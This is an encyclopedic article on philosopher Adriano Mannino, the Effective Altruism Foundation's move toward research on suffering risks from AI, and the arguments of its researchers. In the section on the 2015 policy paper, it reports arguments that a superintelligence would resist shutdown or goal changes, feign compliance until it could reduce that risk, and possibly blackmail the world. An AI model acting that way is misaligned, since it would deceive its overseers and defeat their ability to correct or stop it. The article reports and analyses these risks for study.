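# Adriano Mannino and the Effective Altruism Foundation's early priority on suffering risks from advanced AI

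## Mannino's role at the Effective Altruism Foundation and how its priorities moved

Adriano Mannino is a philosopher who co-founded the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a charity in Basel, Switzerland. He was its co-president and later president, and left at the end of 2016. He studied philosophy and law in Bern and Zurich, took his doctorate at LMU Munich, and works on normative ethics, decision theory, political theory and the ethics of AI, according to *Adriano Mannino*, a biographical page from the Parmenides Foundation, a German research foundation.

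The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was a small charity. It and the two associations that preceded it spent about 1.1 million Swiss francs in 2015 and passed 65% of that on to other charities, according to the accounts on its transparency page. EAF has a place in the history of thinking about AI because it housed and funded a research project called the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). FRI's researchers turned to the danger that a future shaped by AI could contain suffering on an astronomical scale, which is distinct from the more familiar fear that AI could wipe out humanity. People outside the charity took up the idea. For instance, the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford cited FRI's work in its research agenda, according to EAF's own *Annual Review 2017*. EAF has been in formal liquidation since December 2024. Its work on the subject continues at the Center on Long-Term Risk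 (CLR), a London charity that began as an EAF project, according to CLR's *Transparency* page.

Effective altruism, from which the charity took its name, is a philosophy and a social movement. Lucius Caviola, another co-founder of EAF and a former director, describes its aim as using evidence and reason to find the most effective ways to benefit others. Its followers compare causes as different as malaria and factory farming and try to put money and careers where they will do the most good. Many of them accept longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. The usual argument is that future people matter as much as those alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that present choices can affect their lives.

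Longtermists can focus on different kinds of risk. An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A suffering risk (s-risk) is a risk of events that cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts, relative to the suffering expected in the future. An event can be one kind of catastrophe without being the other. If all life on Earth died, nobody there would be left to suffer, whereas a civilisation that survived and spread could contain far more suffering than the Earth ever has. Which risk seems more urgent depends partly on one's ethics. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering, so a longtermist who holds such a view has a clear reason to take s-risks seriously. This combination of views came to define EAF, though it did not at the start.

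### From two associations to one foundation

EAF nominally had two predecessors, both associations in Basel. The older was GBS Switzerland, the local chapter of the Giordano Bruno Foundation, a secular-humanist foundation in Germany. The other was Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH). EAF's charter dates from 24 July 2015. GBS Switzerland handed over all its activities and funds that November, and EACH closed on 15 December. The division of labour between the two associations had little to do with their aims. EACH obtained tax-deductible status a bit earlier, so it received some large early donations and hired some of the staff. Both associations paid for the same projects, so it makes sense to add their figures together.

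In the charter, the founders gave EAF the purpose of improving the lives of as many sentient beings as possible. This meant all beings able to have experiences, so animals were included from the start. The founders also named poverty reduction, the reduction of animal suffering, international cooperation and stability, and responsible approaches to future technologies. The last could include AI, but they mentioned neither AI nor s-risks.

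The foundation's projects were just as varied. Sentience Politics campaigned for animals, largely through Swiss ballot initiatives, including one in Basel to grant basic rights to primates. Raising for Effective Giving (REG) raised money from professional poker players, including two of its co-founders, Liv Boeree and Igor Kurganov. An outreach programme ran talks, conferences and local groups. FRI researched how to reduce future suffering.

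It is only partly clear who ran all this. Caviola and Mannino both appear as co-founders. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Financial Statement 2016* for FRI lists the board as of June 2017, with Lukas Gloor as president and Jonas Vollmer as vice-president. Gloor and Vollmer had sat on the board since 2015, as had the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, and David Althaus and Ruairí Donnelly had joined in 2016. Mannino therefore shared the board with several people who were involved in the research.

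A job notice from about autumn 2015, in the *Working At EA Organizations series* on a forum for effective altruists, described FRI as EAF's "sister-organization". FRI was looking for someone to study AI trajectories, technological forecasting and "all things far-future-related", and applicants were to contact Brian Tomasik or Gloor. By the time of the 2016 accounts, FRI was formally a project of EAF as well as a recognised Swiss club, and EAF managed all its money.

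### Where the money went, 2013 to 2016

A charity's budget is better evidence of its priorities than its mission statement, as long as one excludes money that others directed. Donors directed much of the money that passed through EAF's predecessors. In 2014, they could say which international charities they wanted to support, and the board followed every such wish. Because those grants reflect what the donors cared about, the board's and staff's own preferences show in how the rest was spent.

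In 2013, grants to other organisations took about 70% of all expenses. The rest went almost entirely to animals, with about 25% of all expenses going to Sentience Politics and at most 5% left for research and everything else. EAF later gave 2014 as the launch year of Sentience Politics, so the project must have existed in some form before then. From 2014 the accounts are detailed enough to compare. The amounts below are in Swiss francs and leave out grants passed on to other charities.

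| | 2014, spent | 2015, spent | 2016, unrestricted donations allotted | 2016, all donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research (FRI from 2015) | 29,204 | 72,261 | 438,622 | 491,016 |
| Sentience Politics | 112,524 | 112,431 | 90,630 | 225,317 |
| Outreach (in 2014, movement building and operations) | 110,894 | 131,413 | 279,592 | 330,264 |
| Raising for Effective Giving | 47,812 | 75,166 | 69,073 | 203,694 |
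| Total | 300,434 | 391,271 | 877,918 | 1,250,293 |
| Research as a share of the total | about 10% | about 18% | about 50% | about 39% |

Research went from the smallest item to the largest in two years. Sentience Politics received nearly four times as much as research in 2014 and about one and a half times as much in 2015. In 2016, research received far more than Sentience Politics.

The columns for 2014 and 2015 show spending, but the 2016 column shows donations that EAF allotted to each project, whether or not the project spent them that year. In 2016 FRI received CHF 565,148 and spent CHF 245,154, mostly on salaries, contractors, travel and accommodation. It ended the year with a surplus of CHF 315,703. Spending on FRI therefore rose a little more than threefold between 2015 and 2016, whereas comparing 2015 spending with the 2016 allotment gives a sixfold rise. The 2014 figure for "research"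 also covers a GBS Switzerland blog called Crucial Considerations.

With those allowances made, the most informative part of the 2016 accounts is the split between restricted and unrestricted donations. Donors restricted CHF 372,375 to particular projects, but only CHF 52,394 of that, about 14%, went to FRI. Sentience Politics and REG each received more than twice as much. FRI still received the most overall because EAF gave it half of the unrestricted money, which EAF could allocate at its discretion. EAF said it considered donors' interests and preferences, along with the board's judgment of how effective each project was and how much more money it could use. Donors therefore had some influence over the unrestricted money too, but the push towards FRI came largely from within EAF.

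The contrast is even sharper in EAF's fundraising for outside charities. It raised $586,400 for them from January to September 2016, of which about 70% went to projects against global poverty and 14% to AI safety. The AI safety money was not specifically for s-risks. EAF's fundraisers collected for AI organisations including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, neither of which had suffering as its main concern.

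FRI's budget covered more than AI. Its researchers also worked on moral philosophy and on how to choose between causes when the long-term effects of any action are so uncertain. The accounts do not divide the money by subject, but they support the claim that EAF moved towards research on future suffering. AI was a large and growing part of that research.

### The departure at the end of 2016

In an undated farewell notice, the Effective Altruism Foundation announced that its board had "last week" accepted Mannino's resignation as president and as a member. EAF called him "the main creative mind behind many of our activities" and wrote that neither the charity nor the movement in German-speaking countries would have grown so fast without him. It said the considerations behind the decision included "strategic differences between Adriano and our management", his plans to concentrate on research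 and writing, and the wish to avoid conflicts of interest with new projects he intended to co-found. EAF added that the board had concluded that separate projects would best serve the goal they still shared of reducing the suffering of all sentient beings.

Mannino probably left EAF's board in the last weeks of 2016. On 5 January, the EA Newsletter (2017) reported that he had resigned to work on his own projects and that EAF had published its plans for the new year. *Our plans for 2017* mentions "our recent leadership change" and gives only an estimate of donations for the last quarter of 2016. A year later, EAF's staff dated a "change in executive management" to the end of 2016. Neither passage names Mannino, and a board's president need not belong to the executive management, so his resignation and the management change may have been separate events. FRI had published its main article on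 s-risks that autumn, which would mean Mannino was still on the board when it came out.

EAF did not explain what the strategic differences were, and there is no account of them from Mannino. He and the management may have disagreed over changes the charity made next. Its staff had doubled in 2016, from about 12.5 full-time posts to 25, and in their review of 2017 the new managers concluded that EAF had grown too fast in some areas without adequate long-term planning. They reduced the number to 18.5, with about half of the drop coming from the separation of Sentience Politics. They also ended that project's international expansion, which had begun only in the second half of 2016, loosened central control over the projects, and began describing EAF as a "project incubator" instead of a think tank. EAF linked none of these changes to Mannino, so the disagreement may have been about something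 else. Nothing in its account suggests that he resisted the turn to s-risks or left because it was going too slowly.

### The priority after Mannino

The shift continued without interruption. For 2017, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) expected to put most unrestricted donations into outreach and FRI, and it advised donors who wanted to support Sentience Politics to earmark their gifts. FRI's top research priority was "suffering-focused AI safety", a general term for attempts to prevent the AI scenarios that would produce the most suffering. EAF's staff considered the field highly promising and noted that few researchers were working on it. They cautioned that an internal review was under way and that details might change.

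The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) changed its priorities, mostly by narrowing its focus. In June 2017 it announced that Sentience Politics would continue as two independent organisations, one for Swiss politics and one for research on animal advocacy, which removed the charity's largest animal project from its accounts. By December EAF had a new vision statement that promised "special attention" to steering the future away from "dystopian outcomes (s-risks)". Its provisional budget for 2018 allocated CHF 318,188 of CHF 953,679 to FRI. This was the largest share, at 33%, ahead of community building at 28%. FRI's share was down from half in 2016, but the 2018 figure was planned spending, and FRI had CHF 417,281 in reserve, enough for about 16 months.

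A year later, and about two years after Mannino left, AI became central to how the charity described itself. Stefan Torges and Jonas Vollmer, by then EAF's co-executive directors, wrote in *Our plans for 2019* (2018) that it was currently concentrating on the worst risks of astronomical suffering from advanced AI. EAF was handing most of its community-building work to other groups, and donors could generally no longer earmark a gift for a single project.

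### How much of this was Mannino's doing

EAF began to redirect its money while Mannino was on the board, but committed to s-risks in writing only after he had left. He helped to found and lead the organisation, and unless the board settled the 2016 allotment after his resignation, he took part in the decision to give FRI half of the unrestricted funds. EAF did not publish the date of that decision, who proposed it or how the board members voted. The accounts therefore do not show whether Mannino, as president, drove the change or only presided over it.

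EAF's tribute to him does not settle the matter either. Its phrase "many of our activities" could include FRI, but it would be just as true if he had thought up only the animal campaigns and the outreach. His biography at the Parmenides Foundation credits him with co-founding and leading three non-profit organisations "in the areas of human rights, animal rights, and AI safety", without naming them. The mention of AI safety shows that he regards it as part of his record as an organiser, but not that he set FRI's agenda. The 2015 job notice, which sent would-be researchers to Tomasik and Gloor, suggests that others handled at least the recruiting.

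Mannino wrote more about animals than about AI in those years. The same biography lists seven of his publications from 2012 to 2016. Five deal with animals or nature, including policy papers on cultured meat and primate rights, and one deals with the psychology of cognitive enhancement. The other is a 2015 policy paper on AI, written with five others, including Metzinger, Althaus and Gloor.

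## What Mannino has said publicly about AI

The main public statement on AI from Mannino's years at EAF is the 2015 policy paper *Künstliche Intelligenz*, in which Mannino, Althaus and colleagues asked politicians and the public to treat AI as a global priority, like climate change or the prevention of war. EAF published the German text on 12 November and an English version, *Artificial Intelligence: Opportunities and Risks*, in December.

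Six people wrote the paper. The preferred citation puts Mannino first and the other five in alphabetical order, which suggests that he led the work, but the text does not attribute any chapter or argument to him. Althaus, Gloor and Jonathan Erhardt were research staff at EAF, Adrian Hutter was at the physics department in Basel, and Metzinger was a professor of philosophy in Mainz. Eight professors, most of them in AI or computing, endorsed the main points. Metzinger (2017) answered an interviewer's questions about the paper in *Fukushima der künstlichen Intelligenz*. The paper is therefore good evidence of what Mannino was willing to sign as EAF's co-president, but weaker evidence of which ideas were his.

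The first two chapters cover AI as it was in 2015 and over the next few decades. In 2010, trading algorithms interacted in unforeseen ways, and some major US shares lost more than 90% of their value within minutes before recovering. The authors thought a similar failure in military systems would be less likely to correct itself. They also cited an estimate that 47% of American jobs would probably be automatable within 10 to 20 years, and wanted governments to look into a basic income. The risk of large-scale suffering comes up mainly in the last two chapters, on superintelligence and artificial consciousness.

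### The argument about superintelligence

Mannino and colleagues defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of unfamiliar environments. A superintelligence would surpass people in every respect, including scientific creativity, common sense and social skills, and it might or might not be conscious. They thought machines would probably overtake humans one day, because processors work millions of times faster than neurons and software is easy to copy and edit. They cited a survey of the hundred most-cited AI experts, a majority of whom thought human-level AI was likely before 2050. Estimates varied widely, but their argument requires only a non-negligible chance of such an AI this century.

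An AI pursues whatever its goal function specifies, which could be almost anything, so Mannino and his co-authors considered it a mistake to assume that every superintelligence would care about ethics as people typically do. Its builders determine its goals, whether they mean to or not. Some critics had objected that giving an AI human values amounts to enslaving it. Mannino and his co-authors replied that a machine has no "true" goal before someone builds it, so the builders are not overriding anything, and compared the process to bringing up children. Following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, they divided the difficulty of doing this well into the technical problem of expressing a complex goal in code without unintended results and the moral problem of deciding what the goal should be.

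Although goals can vary enormously, some intermediate steps help with nearly all of them. If someone destroys an AI or changes its goal, it will no longer pursue the original goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. More knowledge, technology, physical resources and intelligence are also useful for almost any goal. An AI that could improve itself might do so repeatedly and quickly become far more capable. The authors concluded that an AI whose goal function gave no weight to the welfare of sentient beings would cause death and suffering wherever that was useful for its goal.

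The authors argued that a superintelligence would, by definition, be clever enough to foresee an attempt to switch it off. It would do what its makers wanted until it had found a way to reduce the risk of a shutdown. It might also use unknown security flaws to get into the systems of banks or nuclear arsenals and blackmail the world. Mannino's list of essays, talks and media features at the Parmenides Foundation includes an undated piece on the same point in the German online magazine Telepolis. Its title says that readers are wrong if they think they can simply pull the plug in an emergency.

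On policy, the authors argued that costly precautions are worthwhile even against an unlikely disaster if the stakes are high enough. In terms of expected value, a precaution that costs C is worth taking when it lowers the probability of a loss L by more than C/L, so the larger the loss, the smaller the reduction needed. The authors also wrote that researchers might get only one attempt at giving a superintelligence ethical goals. They considered it defensible to rate the long-term risks of AI research above those of global warming.

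This is a reasonable argument for taking the subject seriously, but its threshold is very low. The authors wanted AI among the global priorities if their scenarios had a more than infinitesimal probability, a standard that many other remote dangers would meet. A large possible loss justifies a precaution only if the precaution works, and they did not estimate how much safety research would reduce the risk. They also pointed out that human ethical goals are a tiny subset of all possible goals, but this matters less than it seems to because builders do not pick goals at random. The danger depends on how hard it is to specify a goal correctly, and the authors said little about this beyond Russell's two problems.

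In the passage on the stakes, they wrote that a superintelligence whose goals conflicted with the preferences of sentient beings might not only threaten humanity but also cause more suffering than would ever have existed without it. They cited an essay by Brian Tomasik on FRI's website for this claim about suffering but did not explain how it could happen. For total suffering to grow, such an AI would have to keep sentient beings alive or create new ones. The chapter on artificial consciousness describes one way vast numbers of new sentient beings could come into existence.

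### Machines that could suffer

People can harm a sentient being in a way that matters to the being itself, the authors wrote. To explain what suffering would require in a machine, they used four conditions from Metzinger's earlier work:

1. The system is conscious.
2. It has a phenomenal self-model, that is, a conscious representation of itself.
3. It can represent negative states within that self-model. The authors equated these with violations of its subjective preferences.
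4. The self-model is "transparent" in a technical sense: what the system perceives feels irrevocably real, so the system cannot distance itself from the content of its self-model and has to identify with it.

High intelligence is not one of the conditions, so a superintelligence might be unable to suffer, while a much less capable machine might suffer a great deal. The conditions are also hard to apply because they describe a system's inner life and do not include a test that an outside observer could use.

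The authors reported a fairly solid expert consensus that machine consciousness is possible, at least in neuromorphic computers, whose hardware has the same functional organisation as a biological brain. Their evidence for this consensus was thin. They cited seven works by five writers, including two works by Metzinger himself, and no survey of expert opinion. They acknowledged more disagreement about which machines would be conscious, particularly whether a mere simulation of a brain would be. They cited the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom for the view that it could be, and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi against it. Given this uncertainty, they took the cautious position that many sufficiently complex computers, including ones without brain-like hardware, might conceivably be able to suffer.

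People could send machines to clear mines without worrying about harming them if no machine could be conscious, but if some machines are conscious, this could be a serious wrong that the people responsible might not notice. The paper's example was the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss attempt to simulate a brain. Researchers might induce depressive states in many copies of a virtual brain to study depression, and every copy would be a victim if the virtual brain were conscious.

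The danger is so large because software can be copied. If developers wrongly classify a system as unconscious and it then runs in a billion copies, they may harm a billion beings instead of one, although their moral error is no greater. In the chapter on automation, the authors had already discussed the economist Robin Hanson's idea that companies might one day employ simulated human brains, which could be copied at will and run much faster than biological ones. They called Hanson's speculations controversial and did not regard them as the most likely future, but they asked whether such workers would suffer, possibly while doing forced labour. In the worst case, they wrote, AI could lead to an astronomical number of victims. They concluded that slightly better values and factual judgments would not be enough in a world with far more sentient beings, and that both would have to improve massively.

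This argument does not depend on a superintelligence escaping human control. Machines that did exactly what their owners wanted could suffer in enormous numbers if the owners did not know or did not care. The argument could also help explain the claim the authors took from Tomasik, because a superintelligence indifferent to suffering might find it useful to run sentient software, but they did not make that connection.

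### Ethics commissions, but no general ban

Two of the paper's nine recommendations deal with artificial consciousness. The paper recommends that governments fund research by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists into which natural and artificial systems can suffer. It also recommends that ethics commissions strictly supervise research on neuromorphic computers and simulated living beings, much as they already review animal experiments. Finally, it advises avoiding or delaying the creation of artificial beings that can suffer, especially by accident. Such beings could appear in very large numbers and would probably have no rights at first, because nobody would represent them politically. The executive summary omits this last piece of advice, the most far-reaching of the three.

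They did not extend it to AI research in general, arguing that a ban on all risky AI research would be impracticable and would quickly drive the work to countries with lower safety standards. They thought economic and military competition would almost certainly lead to a dangerous arms race in which developers would sacrifice safety for speed and lower costs. They instead proposed international research collaboration modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They also recommended that funding bodies require applicants to describe the safety aspects of their projects and take suitable precautions.

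The objection to a ban also applies to the ethics commissions, since a laboratory that did not want supervision could move abroad. Fewer would probably do so, because supervision is less of a burden than a ban. International agreements could limit the problem in both cases. The authors did not discuss this.

The research they asked for in 2015, and were seeking funding for, has since become easier to find. Geoff Keeling, a philosopher and staff research scientist at Google, has written a book on AI welfare with Winnie Street, which Cambridge University Press is to publish. They wrote it as fellows of the Institute of Philosophy in London, so it does not state Google's policy.

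The proposal for supervision has aged less well. It was meant for brain-like hardware and simulated living beings, whereas today's most capable AI systems are built around language models that run on conventional chips. The authors noted that other complex computers might also suffer, which could apply to these systems, but they left such computers out of the proposed rule. Regulators who followed it exactly could therefore leave out the systems that people use most.

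### Extinction and suffering in one paper

The paper calls superintelligence a possible existential risk to humanity and also warns of suffering on an astronomical scale. These two concerns later came to stand for different priorities, but the paper does not rank them or use the term "s-risk".

The organisations they recommended suggest where EAF saw its allies. They named FHI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Boston as sources of information on the risks of AI, along with EAF itself for German-speaking countries. They described MIRI as the only organisation in the world that gave top priority to the theoretical and technical problems of AI safety. They did not list FRI, which appears only in the bibliography, as the publisher of Tomasik's essay.

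The executive summary also emphasizes the more familiar concern, existential risk. It warns about superintelligence, proposes ethics commissions and mentions the possibility that machines could suffer, but omits the point that the number of victims could be astronomical. This choice may reflect the intended audience or the wish for endorsements from AI professors. Mannino put his name to a version of the s-risk argument about a year before FRI published its main article on the subject, but did not present it as the main reason to worry about AI.

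The English summary in the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015) differs slightly from the German one. The German summary calls it probable that by the end of the century AI will surpass humans as far as humans surpass chimpanzees, while the English summary calls this "plausible". The English summary is more direct about sentience, stating that certain AI systems are likely to be able to suffer. The German summary instead calls for supervision of projects whose brain-like, self-optimising systems would very probably have this capacity. Loose translation may explain both differences.

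EAF later added a notice to its page for the paper, warning that the paper was out of date and did not necessarily represent the charity's current views. The notice is undated and gives no reasons, so it is unclear which parts EAF no longer endorsed.

### From superintelligence to democracy

After leaving EAF, Mannino published mostly on other subjects, including the pandemic and whom doctors should treat first when they cannot treat everyone. Some of this work was about digital technology, such as a 2020 book chapter on whether a liberal democracy can justify banning fake news.

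He returned to AI in 2023, seven years after he left EAF, in a chapter on its potential to cause crises. He wrote it with Marina Moreno and Nikil Mukerji, who were also at LMU Munich. According to a summary by the editors, Grimm, Pechlaner and Zöllner, in *Medien*, the chapter went through the dangers in the short, medium and long term, as the 2015 paper had done. It warned that deepfakes could make fake news more dangerous. For the longer term, the three asked whether artificial consciousness and superintelligence were possible. They thought technological progress could become explosive, and considered it hardly possible to foresee what would happen if billions of superhuman models worked on scientific problems, including their own improvement.

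His more recent work is largely about politics. His Harvard Kennedy School profile describes his current focus as the ethics and democratic governance of AI, neurotechnology and biotechnology. In his project there, he asks which threats from AI to liberal democracies are the most serious, and which strategies against them are the most effective for activists, policy-makers and philanthropists with limited resources. An effective altruist would frame the question in much the same way, though the cause is different. Power for Democracies, a nonprofit that evaluates civil society initiatives, funds the project and has Mannino as a senior advisor. He has also given a talk, "Democracy in the Age of AI", at TEDx Saarbrigge, whose speaker page lists animal welfare, public health and climate change among his other interests.

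None of these descriptions mentions s-risks. The closest is the 2023 discussion of artificial consciousness, which the editors do not connect with large-scale suffering. Short profiles leave out a great deal, so this is only weak evidence that Mannino has changed his mind. His 2023 handbook chapter on the critique of aggregationism, the view that harms to different individuals add up, may be more relevant. Its subtitle is about whether numbers count. The 2015 warning about copied minds depends largely on the number of victims, so doubts about aggregation would weaken it. However, handbook chapters often survey a debate without taking a side, and the title does not show whether Mannino shares those doubts.

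## The case for putting suffering risks from AI first, from FRI to the Center on Long-Term Risk

The case for putting s-risks first is older than EAF. Brian Tomasik, one of FRI's researchers, wrote an early version, *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, in December 2011 and revised it until 2019. Tomasik (2011) asked whether colonising space would increase or reduce total suffering, and thought an increase was about 70% likely. In 2016 his colleagues at FRI added an ethical argument for giving suffering priority and a reason to concentrate on AI.

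### Tomasik's estimate

Tomasik doubted that human values would decide what happens in space. Competition could favour ruthlessly efficient agents over ones that care about leisure or relationships, and perhaps only a single dominant power could prevent this. That power might be an AI with a goal people would find pointless. He did not expect greater intelligence to solve the problem, since many brilliant people know how farm animals suffer and still eat meat.

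Even if humans kept control, Tomasik thought space colonisation would probably multiply suffering. Settlers might spread wild animals to other planets. Scientists or AIs might run detailed simulations of evolution or war whose inhabitants could feel pain. Large AI systems might also contain "suffering subroutines", his term for learning algorithms so similar to the pain processes in animal brains that they would suffer too. He added that something nobody has thought of yet might matter more than any of these.

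For each danger, Tomasik looked for an opposite effect, such as the chance that humans might rescue wild animals on other planets from their suffering. But nobody has found any such animals, and many people might refuse to interfere with them. Living things on a planet capture only a tiny fraction of the energy their star gives off. A civilisation that harvested much more could run vastly more computation, and suffering would grow unless hardly any of that computation involved it. This is the strongest part of his case because it holds for almost any purpose the settlers might have, but it assumes that computations can suffer.

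He also considered the objection that crueller aliens might colonise the same region if humans did not. Suppose that aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering and humans acting on human values only 0.5. Let P be the probability that aliens would come if humans stayed, and Q the probability that something else, such as a rogue AI, would take over the colonisation that humans began and also cause 1 unit. The expected suffering is then Q + 0.5(1 − Q) if humans go and P if they stay, so going is better only if P is greater than 0.5 + 0.5Q. With Q at 0.5, P would have to exceed 75%, and Tomasik found it hard to be that confident about aliens. The numbers are only illustrative, and he gave the many assumptions behind them as a main reason he remained unsure whether colonisation would make things better or worse.

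Although Tomasik worried about space colonisation, he advised against trying to stop it. He thought someone would probably go ahead anyway, and that opponents had only a tiny chance of complete victory. He preferred a bargain in which supporters get to colonise space but give more weight to preventing suffering. The two sides will keep dealing with each other, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where strategies that begin by cooperating tend to do well. A bargain would also help if he was wrong about colonisation, which he thought was roughly 30% likely. He resisted the idea of a bargain at first, and credited Carl Shulman with persuading him.

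Tomasik's 70% estimate covers only suffering, not any happiness that colonisation would create. Someone who thinks enough happiness can make up for suffering could accept his estimate and still want humanity to spread. The case for putting s-risks first therefore also needs an argument about ethics.

### Four intuitions about suffering

In *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Gloor (2016) offered four intuitions, any of which could lead someone to give suffering priority. The essay came out on 26 August 2016, while Mannino was still on EAF's board, but Gloor is the only listed author and the essay does not mention Mannino, so there is no evidence that Mannino helped write it.

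One intuition is that helping those who exist matters more than creating new happy beings. Gloor imagined a traveller who can fly to either of two planets. On one, the traveller could make 1,000 miserable beings happy. On the other, which is empty, the traveller could create a million happy beings. Many people would choose to help the 1,000. But they would be more troubled by creating a million miserable beings than by failing to create a million happy ones. If this asymmetry is right, the huge happy populations that some longtermists hope for count for much less than the miserable ones that might come with them.

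Gloor also suggested that nothing can make up for suffering as bad as torture. He asked whether readers would rather die painlessly now or endure a week of the worst possible torture, followed by forty years of bliss in a virtual world. Some people would choose the torture and the forty years, but he pointed out that accepting a trade for oneself doesn't show that it is fair to others. Crossing hot sand to swim in the sea can be worth it because the same person gets to swim. It is much less clear that someone with a computer that creates experiences should create moments of burning feet along with a larger number of unconnected moments of swimming. This matters for s-risks because the minds that suffer in such a future would mostly not be the ones that benefit from it.

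A third way to reach the same priority is to think of happiness as the absence of suffering, as many Buddhists and Epicureans do. In Gloor's example, 1,000 perfectly content monks are meditating in a temple that will collapse and kill them in ten minutes. Nobody can save them, but a harmless gas would make them euphoric until then. Releasing it seems nice but not urgent, whereas turning the mild suffering of 1,000 people into agony would be terrible.

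Finally, many people value additional happiness less the more of it there already is. They would rather have ten billion perfectly happy people than a billion times as many whose lives are worth living but include some strong suffering. Few would say that another victim of extreme suffering matters less because there are already so many other victims.

Gloor acknowledged that some of the views built on these intuitions face well-known difficulties, such as defending an exact threshold above which no amount of happiness can compensate for suffering. He also noted that most suffering-focused views leave room for other values, so one can share all four intuitions and still consider human extinction a terrible loss. How much to do about s-risks then depends on how likely they are and whether anyone can prevent them.

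### From the ethics to a priority

A month later, FRI published its main article on these questions, Althaus and Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They credited Tomasik with essentially coining the term "suffering risk". Their argument has five premises:

1. The future may contain far more sentient beings than have existed so far, especially if humans or AIs colonise space.
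2. There is a significant probability that it will contain suffering in cosmically significant amounts.
3. Many value systems give great weight to preventing such suffering, including some that are not suffering-focused.
4. Steering away from very bad futures is probably easier than bringing about an ideal one.
5. Hardly anyone is working on this, so some of the best opportunities are probably still open.

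They concluded that people who care about the long-term future should put more resources into reducing s-risks. They also argued that people with suffering-focused values should prioritize s-risks over extinction risks.

To show how s-risks differ from x-risks, Althaus and Gloor imagined a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The unhappy individuals would number more than a quadrillion times the people alive today, and Althaus and Gloor counted the event as an s-risk. But it is not an x-risk, because humanity would have survived and fulfilled almost all of its potential, with ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. At most, the future would have been slightly better if the extra beings had been happy too.

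Their definition compares suffering only with other expected suffering, so no amount of happiness elsewhere stops the event from being an s-risk. But it might not qualify if people already expected far more suffering than 10²⁵ unhappy lives contain. The example works only if that number is large by comparison, which the two authors assumed.

Whether such an event should change anyone's priorities depends on what they called the normative exchange rate, the amount of happiness that can make up for a given amount of suffering. If one happy life cancels one unhappy life, the event removes only a ten-billionth of the future's value. The unhappy lives would outweigh all the happy ones only if each counted more than ten billion times as much as a happy one.

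Althaus and Gloor drew a general rule from this. Preventing extinction is good by a person's own values only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering is higher than that person's exchange rate. Someone who expects 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, but thinks it takes 1,000 to make up for one, should not want to make that future more likely. They compared preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures, and wanted people with suffering-focused values to make sure that as few tickets as possible led to terrible futures.

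If extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally, they expected the future to contain more happiness than suffering, perhaps by quite a large factor. They did not claim that it would probably be bad on balance. Some prominent effective altruists had told them privately that the ratio was about a million to one, which they thought far too high. Factory farming, for example, has made the overall effect of technology on animals negative. They also argued that people avoid thinking about horrific possibilities and are prone to wishful thinking. This may explain why others neglect s-risks, but it is weak evidence of how likely s-risks are.

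Their main argument about probability was that vast suffering could come about in many different ways. Each may be unlikely, but the chance that at least one happens could be fairly high. For instance, ten independent possibilities with a 2% chance each would give a combined chance of about 18%. But the possibilities they described are not independent. Most involve both space colonisation and sentient machines, so if machines cannot be conscious, most of them could not happen.

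Althaus and Gloor acknowledged that there are also many ways an indifferent process could create happy minds by accident. But they argued that accidental suffering is more likely than accidental happiness of a kind people would care about, because what people value is complex and easy to miss.

### Why AI became the main lever

The essay *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Gloor, November 2016) tied this priority to AI. It began with two points that the 2015 policy paper had also made about superintelligence, that greater intelligence does not bring better goals and that resources are useful for nearly any goal. Gloor gave the example of a superintelligent AI built only to minimise spam in people's inboxes. It could understand every moral objection to killing the people who might send spam, but would have no reason to act on those objections. It might even use the computing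 power of a whole galaxy to raise its confidence of success from 99.99% to 99.991%. Even a modest goal could therefore lead an AI to colonise space.

Most of the good people do today fades as societies change. Some institutions last longer, such as Gloor's example of the US Constitution, which still shapes politics after more than two centuries. A superintelligence would protect its goals and might stay in control for millions or even billions of years, so whoever influenced those goals would influence everything that followed. It would also turn more matter and energy into computation than any other coloniser. Gloor called AI "the ultimate lever" because it combined the most lasting influence with the highest stakes.

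He wrote that if an AI with the wrong values killed everyone on Earth, the best remaining hope would be that the machines it sent into space were not sentient.

The essay depends heavily on the possibility of artificial sentience. Gloor argued that the leading theories of consciousness allow for it in at least some circumstances, and that very few philosophers think consciousness requires carbon. He concluded that unless people are very confident that computers cannot suffer, they should expect most future suffering to occur in scenarios where a superintelligence colonises space. He anticipated the objection that this reasoning lets huge stakes make up for tiny probabilities, and replied that neither superintelligence nor space colonisation requires new physics. That is a fair answer to doubts about whether they are possible, but it does not show that anyone alive today can improve the outcome.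 Magnus Vinding, who shares the aim of reducing suffering, disputed the essay point by point in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

Gloor thanked Althaus and four others for their comments and editing. Mannino is not among them.

### How AI could cause suffering on this scale

Suffering could be a by-product of an AI's work. Gloor suggested that an AI might use sentient robots to colonise space, or simulate evolution on other planets to learn what alien civilisations probably want. In *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, a later introduction for CLR, DiGiovanni compared sentient digital workers with enslaved people, whose owners mostly wanted cheap labour and gave no moral weight to the suffering it involved. He noted that nobody knows how hard it would be to design digital workers that suffer little or not at all. The risk is small if this is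 very easy, but an AI that does not care about suffering would have no reason to make even a slight extra effort to prevent it.

Someone could also cause suffering on purpose. Sadistic people may be more likely than others to seek power, and a dictator with advanced technology might stay in power indefinitely. AIs might also come to want to harm others, for instance because spite or revenge helped them succeed in training.

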